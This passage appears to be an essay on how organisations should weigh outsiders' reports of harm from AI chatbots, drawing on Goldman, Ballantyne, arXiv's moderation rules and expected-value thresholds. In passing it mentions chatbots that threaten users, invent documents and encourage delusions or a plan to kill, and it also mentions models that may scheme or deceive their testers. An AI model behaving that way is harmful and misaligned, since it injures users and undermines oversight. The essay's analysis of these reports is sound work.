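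The engineer can still test the first sentence on the next model. The other sentences cannot go into a benchmark, and one archive's log is weak evidence about archives in general. But those sentences give the company a reason to ask the librarian for new figures before it closes the complaint.

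## Which credibility filters are justified

An AI company that gets one careful complaint from a librarian will also get many careless ones. The argument for filtering starts from the premises that many claims are wrong and that the company doesn't have enough time to check them all.

There is plenty of evidence that submissions can strain the people who review them. The maintainers of curl, for example, lost time to worthless reports. In November 2025 SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months, partly to ease pressure on moderators, according to its director (Cohen 2026).

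The second premise is probably true, but nobody knows what share of harm claims are wrong. Whether the third is true depends on the claim. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's data with one simple chart, while Thiel needed months and help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm that LAION's dataset contained child sexual abuse material.

These premises show that a field has to choose which claims to check, but not that it may choose by job title. Choosing by job title requires a fourth premise, that the filter separates true claims from false ones well enough to justify losing some true ones. Disputes about outsiders are mostly about whether this premise holds, and that depends on the filter.

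### How a novice can judge experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

Novices have difficulty judging experts by their arguments because many of the statements in them are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can sometimes judge the debate without judging the premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth manner is a much poorer sign, since people can be coached in it.

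Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose two libraries, X and Y, both report that a chatbot invents documents. The effect of the two reports on the odds that the claim is true is

[P(X reports | true) / P(X reports | false)] × [P(Y reports | X reports, true) / P(Y reports | X reports, false)]

Suppose libraries X and Y would each report a real problem 80% of the time and an imaginary one 20% of the time. If each works from its own records, each report multiplies the odds that the problem is real by 4, so two reports multiply them by 16. If Y repeats whatever X reports, Y's report adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats only 40% of X's reports, as long as it is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones.

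People in AI safety learned many of their arguments on the same forums, so a hundred alignment researchers who fear the same catastrophe should not be counted as a hundred independent opinions. The same applies to a hundred critics who all cite the same book. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. For instance, if many competent people compared several experts and chose to rely on the same one, a novice could learn something about that expert from their choice.

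Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for whether to trust them. Someone in 2000 could not check a prediction that an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day could. A novice who sees a person make many such predictions correctly has good reason to trust their next one.

### Trespassing in both directions

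*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) examines what happens when experts pass judgement on questions outside their competence. Unlike Goldman's novice, these experts may not know that they are novices. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he claimed.

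Most trespassing is less obvious, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Whether COMPAS treats defendants fairly is a question for statistics, criminology and law. Someone trained in only one of these may lack the others' evidence, their skills or both. Ballantyne argues that people who recognise this about themselves should become less confident in their answer unless they have a good defence. He considers three:

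- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* This is a fair reason to ignore astrology. But a machine learning researcher who says it about criminology needs to know some criminology, or to have asked someone who does.
- *One's own evidence settles the matter.* This is rare while informed people still disagree.
- *One's own skills carry over.* Barenstein's did, since an economist can plot dates as well as a criminologist can. But skills do not supply missing evidence. Knowing statistics does not tell anyone how often police arrest people for trivial offences in New Orleans.

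Skills sometimes do carry over. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target that appeared to be somewhere else because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had been taught about refraction adjusted in fewer shots than boys who had not. The principle they had learned still held at the new depth. Ballantyne adds that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

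The argument applies equally to AI researchers who judge criminology and criminologists who judge AI. Researchers who trained predictors on the COMPAS data and treated arrests as crimes were trespassing outside their expertise. So was the Red Cross when it misdescribed how chatbots work in a notice to readers. A machine learning reviewer who rejects an interview study as unscientific may be trespassing too, though reviewers seldom think of themselves as outsiders.

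Experts who trespass on another field can learn that field, or they can claim less. Ballantyne allows conditional claims, such as "if arrests are a good measure of offending, this method makes errors equally common in both groups". A computer scientist can defend that claim without knowing any criminology, and a criminologist can see which assumption to check. Ballantyne also distinguishes holding a confident opinion on a question from investigating it, which can be appropriate even without expertise. His argument is therefore a reason for outsiders to draw modest conclusions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the observations they report.

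Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can be less cautious, because they have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that trespassers must also know when to defer and to whom. This is hard for an outsider to AI safety, because someone who has never worked in a field may not know which of its members the others trust.

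### Affiliation, credentials and vocabulary

An author's employer is quick to check and somewhat informative. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on American AI policy. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than those from businesses. However, the study did not check whether the comments were correct, and a comment that cites more sources can still be wrong.

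An apparently neutral filter can exclude outsiders. Tran and colleagues dropped attachments shorter than two pages because earlier work suggested that these seldom contain much substance. That excluded 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. This was reasonable in a study of citations, but a government agency that did the same would lose most of what individuals had sent it.

The preprint server arXiv requires endorsement for first-time authors. In January 2026 it stopped treating an institutional email address as sufficient, but an author can instead ask an established arXiv author for an endorsement. This shifts the filter from where authors work to whom they know. There was a case for dropping the email criterion, because where someone works is weak evidence of quality. But a librarian is more likely to have a university email address than to know an established arXiv author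 in computer science.

Credentials are more informative when they match the claim. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement among experts, who award it when they are satisfied that the holder has mastered their methods and basic facts. A degree therefore also reflects any mistakes those experts share. A psychiatrist's training is a good reason to trust a diagnosis that nobody else can easily check, and a librarian's qualifications are the relevant ones for a claim about how much time a library loses. Showing that a cited book is missing from every catalogue doesn't require a degree.

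Judging people by their fluency in a field's vocabulary was always unfair to outsiders, but fluency used to take effort to acquire, so it was at least a sign of commitment. The AIDS activists, for instance, had to study the vocabulary. Now anyone can get it from a chatbot, so the filter no longer keeps out nonsense. In an article on arXiv's one-year bans, the technology news site TNW wrote that language models make it trivially easy to write text that "reads like science but contains nothing of substance".

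A better replacement is to ask authors to take responsibility for what they submit. LessWrong tells established users who write with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand, and vouch for the result. Moderators can hold authors to that promise even though they cannot see how long anyone spent. arXiv's bans work similarly, and authors can appeal. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the researcher Abalkina welcomes the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and not at legitimate authors.

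### Limits on position papers and rejected posts

In 2025 arXiv also began to require proof of acceptance by a journal or conference after peer review for computer science review articles, which survey earlier research, and position papers, which argue for a view. 404 Media reports that arXiv blamed the large number of papers that AI had made quick and easy to write, and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. According to The Decoder, ordinary research papers are unaffected, though arXiv might extend the requirement to other subjects that develop the same problem.

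arXiv's computer science section takes position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. This rule does little to stop someone who has measured a harm, because a study with new results counts as ordinary research. It is harder on people whose contribution is an argument. Neither Shah and Bender's objection to generated answers nor Selbst and colleagues' five traps involved an experiment. Both were published at computing conferences, so they would have met the requirement, but only after months of review. arXiv's moderators are volunteers who were never meant to judge arguments in detail, so relying on peer review is understandable. But any prejudice among reviewers at journals and conferences now also affects the preprint server that was once a way around them.

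SocArXiv's pause was cruder because it excluded a whole subject, whatever the quality of the paper. But it lasted about three months, and moderators still considered some empirical social science about AI case by case, which made it easier to defend.

The most useful idea comes from LessWrong, where anyone can check the moderators' rejections for mistakes. The moderators review newcomers' first contributions, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they publish the ones they reject, usually with a reason. A researcher could take a random sample of 200 rejected contributions, have several people judge the claims without seeing the moderators' decisions, and estimate the share rejected by mistake. Few other organisations that receive claims of harm make such a check possible.

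### Numbers, reproducible evidence and interests

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Asking for a number is justified when the claim is about how common a harm is, but not when the claim is only that the harm happened, which one good record can establish.

A general preference for numbers also favours harms that are easy to count. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of social bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, and can count the statements that remain. The same models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. A company that relied only on the count of hostile statements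 could wrongly think it had solved the problem.

Requiring reproducible evidence is the best of the common filters because it concerns the claim and not the person making it. Evidence should count as reproducible if a second person can examine and interpret it independently. This includes chat transcripts, photographs, a library's log of searches, and interview notes that a colleague can read. Many people use a narrower definition, a prompt that makes a model misbehave again, which would exclude evidence of beliefs that formed over months of conversation. *Gender Shades* met the narrower definition, and the transcripts that chatbot users donated met the broader one.

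A source's interests deserve attention, but they are a poor reason to reject its claims outright. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could exist because companies funded trials only of drugs that already looked promising. Even so, a reader who knew nothing else would be right to examine the company-funded reports more closely. Outsiders have interests too. GPTZero sells AI-text detectors, and people who sue a chatbot developer stand to gain from proving harm.

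A bias that a whole field shares is a more difficult problem. Goldman points out that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding. A novice who asks other members of the same field for a second opinion will then hear the same exaggeration. Disclosing individual interests cannot reveal a shared bias, so it helps to ask someone whose funding comes from elsewhere.

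### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of filter matters. An organisation receives 1,000 harm reports, of which 50 are true. An affiliation filter passes 60% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, while a filter for reproducible evidence passes 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. The last two rows of the table assume that the filters err independently.

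| Filter | True reports passed | False reports passed | True share of those passed | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% | 0 |
| Affiliation | 30 | 190 | 14% | 20 |
| Reproducible evidence | 40 | about 48 | 46% | 10 |
| Both required | 24 | about 10 | 72% | 26 |
| Either accepted | 46 | 228 | 17% | 4 |

The affiliation filter leaves 220 reports to check, of which 30 are true. The filter for reproducible evidence leaves about 88, of which 40 are true. If staff had time for only 88 checks, they would find all 40 by using the reproducible-evidence filter, but only about 12 true reports by picking 88 at random from the affiliated group. Requiring both rejects more than half of the true reports, though nearly three-quarters of the reports that pass are true.

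A real filter for reproducible evidence might not perform as well. It takes longer to apply than checking an email address. Its ten false rejections may also all involve the same kind of harm, such as slow psychological harm, and the organisation would then keep missing that kind every year.

### When a report is worth checking

Let p be the probability that a report is true, L the loss that the organisation could avoid if it knew about the problem, and C the cost of checking. If nobody checks, the expected avoidable loss is p × L. If somebody does, the organisation pays C and avoids the loss whenever the report is true. It should therefore check when

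p × L > C

or equivalently when p > C / L. This assumes that a check always finds the truth. If it would find a real problem only 70% of the time, the left side should be multiplied by 0.7.

Suppose a check costs $500 and a true report would let the company prevent $20,000 of harm. Checking is then worthwhile whenever a report has more than a 2.5% chance of being true. The average report in the example has a 5% chance, so every report is worth checking before any filter is applied. Reports that fail the affiliation filter are still just worth checking, since 20 of the 780 are true and the expected avoidable loss is about $513 per report. Only about 1.1% of the reports without reproducible evidence are true, so their expected avoidable loss is about $219 each, and the company can reasonably leave them unchecked.

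If a true report would prevent only $4,000 of harm, the threshold for checking rises to 12.5%. An unfiltered report is then no longer worth checking, but one from an affiliated author just barely is. A weak filter can therefore be useful when the stakes are low, but when they are high it excludes reports that are worth checking.

The severity of a reported harm affects L but should not affect p. A frightening report is no more likely to be true, but it should be checked sooner. When staff don't have time for every worthwhile check, they should start with the reports that have the highest p × L per dollar spent on checking.

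The rule can be abused in two ways. A company may count only its own losses and so check too little. L has to include harm to other people, such as the hours library staff spend looking for invented documents. Anyone can also make L enormous by predicting the end of the world, and then even the smallest probability seems to justify any amount of checking. To limit this, L should cover only the harm that checking would help to prevent, and p should fall as a story requires more unlikely steps. It also makes sense to start with a quick check and continue only if p goes up.

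### Investigating, publishing and acting

The rule applies to investigation, which takes few resources and restricts nobody. The standard for publishing is higher because readers will rely on what they read. The author should describe the evidence accurately, explain how someone else could check it and disclose any interests, but need not have proved what caused the harm. Moore and colleagues were justified in publishing what chatbots had written to 19 people without knowing whether the chatbots had made those people ill.

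How probable a claim must be before acting on it depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do. If acting on a true claim saves L and acting on a false one costs W, acting is justified when p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (L + W), where p is the probability that the claim is true. If L is $20,000, a warning notice that would cost $1,000 if mistaken is justified once p passes about 5%, while withdrawing a product at a cost of $80,000 requires p above 80%. Confusing these standards could account for much unfairness to outsiders, as when a company demands proof of cause before it will read a transcript.

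Drug regulators require people who report harm to be identifiable, but not to be important. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, to collect reports of suspected side effects. Patients can report as well as doctors, and suspicion is enough. Under international guidelines, a valid report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter the regulator could contact, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

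Analysts then look for combinations of drug and reaction that are reported unusually often. For chatbots, suppose 50 of 1,000 complaints about one product mention delusions, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about all the others. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. That would be a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, and analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people use each product. It would not show that the chatbot causes delusions, because a newspaper story about one company could produce the same ratio. Regulators follow up drug signals by reading the cases closely and studying medical records, and only then decide whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

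AI would be harder to monitor than drugs. A drug stays the same for years, but a chatbot may change several times between the harm and the report, so anyone reporting harm would have to record the version and the date. Drug companies are also legally required to pass on the reports they receive. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a requirement for AI developers to report serious incidents, though Brazil was considering one.

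### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments also have to choose a standard of evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress used similar language against SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to prevent AI from causing mass casualties. They wrote that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models.

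Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to avoid writing down dangers, because the documents may turn up in court. And some disasters have no small precedents. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

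They propose distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce labels, because labels produce information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of powerful models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

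This distinction between acting and investigating is sound, but Casper and colleagues treat compliance costs weakly. They call the harm from giving some companies unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" but do not estimate it. Fifteen duties could burden a small developer much more, relative to its size, than a large one. Some of the documents could also be empty formalities, which is why Casper and colleagues want courts and the public to be able to examine them.

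They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with statements once made on behalf of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the calls are mistaken. They complain more specifically that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. An article meant to influence policy should disclose more than that, but the omission does not refute its argument.

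The two groups disagree less than the quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had reserved their high standard for highly committal policy, and by July 2025 they too wanted governments to require more disclosure from AI companies and to protect independent researchers. The groups still disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule needs and what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. That is sensible, as long as governments also accept the evidence they already have. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, who said years after *Gender Shades* was published that there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination".

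### Does the field meet its own standards?

AI safety researchers' forecasts of catastrophe are also claims of harm, so the same questions apply to them: how the forecaster arrived at the probability, whether anyone independent has checked it, who paid for the work, and what evidence would count against the forecast.

Forecasts of human extinction do badly on some of these questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject attempts to put a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Goldman's test of past records cannot be applied directly, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but it can be applied to predictions of earlier developments. A forecaster who expects catastrophe because models will soon deceive their testers, or do certain research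 unaided, can give dates for those developments, and other people can check them. A poor record on these predictions would be a reason to trust the forecaster less, though a good one would still leave the forecast of extinction uncertain.

Published alignment research may have a related weakness, a lack of independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie coded all ten alone, and a paper generally can't cite a replication done after it was published. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that outsiders face a stricter demand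 for independent checking.

Navaie's main proposal, from July 2026, is a code of eight principles for the field. They include openness about methods and data, claims no stronger than the evidence, independent verification, routine attempts to break results, and a record of what remains uncertain. The requirements rise with the use that people make of a claim:

| Type of claim | Main requirements |
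|---|---|
| Exploratory idea | Label guesses, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Result that steers research | Analysis plan, full reporting of failures, material for replication |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Independent replication or adversarial testing |
| Claim used to justify deployment or government decisions | All eight principles, with exceptions for dangerous information |

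These levels resemble the separate standards for investigating, publishing and acting, and it would be fair to apply them to outsiders too. A librarian who wants a company to look into invented references should have to meet only the first level, because the request is for an investigation. A safety researcher who uses a forecast of catastrophe to argue for a law is asking for action and should have to meet the last level. The field would fail the test of symmetry if it let its own forecasts influence laws when they had only first-level evidence behind them, but required a replicated study from the librarian.

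It is unclear whether the field holds both kinds of claim to the same standard, because nobody seems to have compared how the same reviewers or officials treat them. There are signs of a double standard in places. For example, some researchers told Transformer that their colleagues read too much into apparent scheming. But other cases are consistent, such as the AI Security Institute's fraud test, which examined what models could do and also took crime figures into account.

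The code could become a new barrier. Its full version calls for registered analysis plans, permanent identifiers for data and formal lists of uncertainties. A research laboratory can meet these requirements, but a support group for chatbot users probably can't. Navaie reduces the burden at the lower levels and suggests random audits to catch people who comply only on paper. A journal or company that adopted the code would have to apply those lower levels to outsiders' reports too, or it would again be filtering evidence by affiliation.

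The code also requires stronger evidence for a claim of safety than for a warning. Navaie quotes Yoshua Bengio's demand for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Bengio was writing about catastrophic risk, where a mistake could be irreversible, so the demand should be weaker for harms that a company can repair. But some harms that outsiders report, including suicide and months in jail, are also irreversible for the people concerned. A developer that accepts Bengio's principle for extinction has to explain why it should be reassured by the lack of a controlled trial when a chatbot has encouraged a user's plan to kill.
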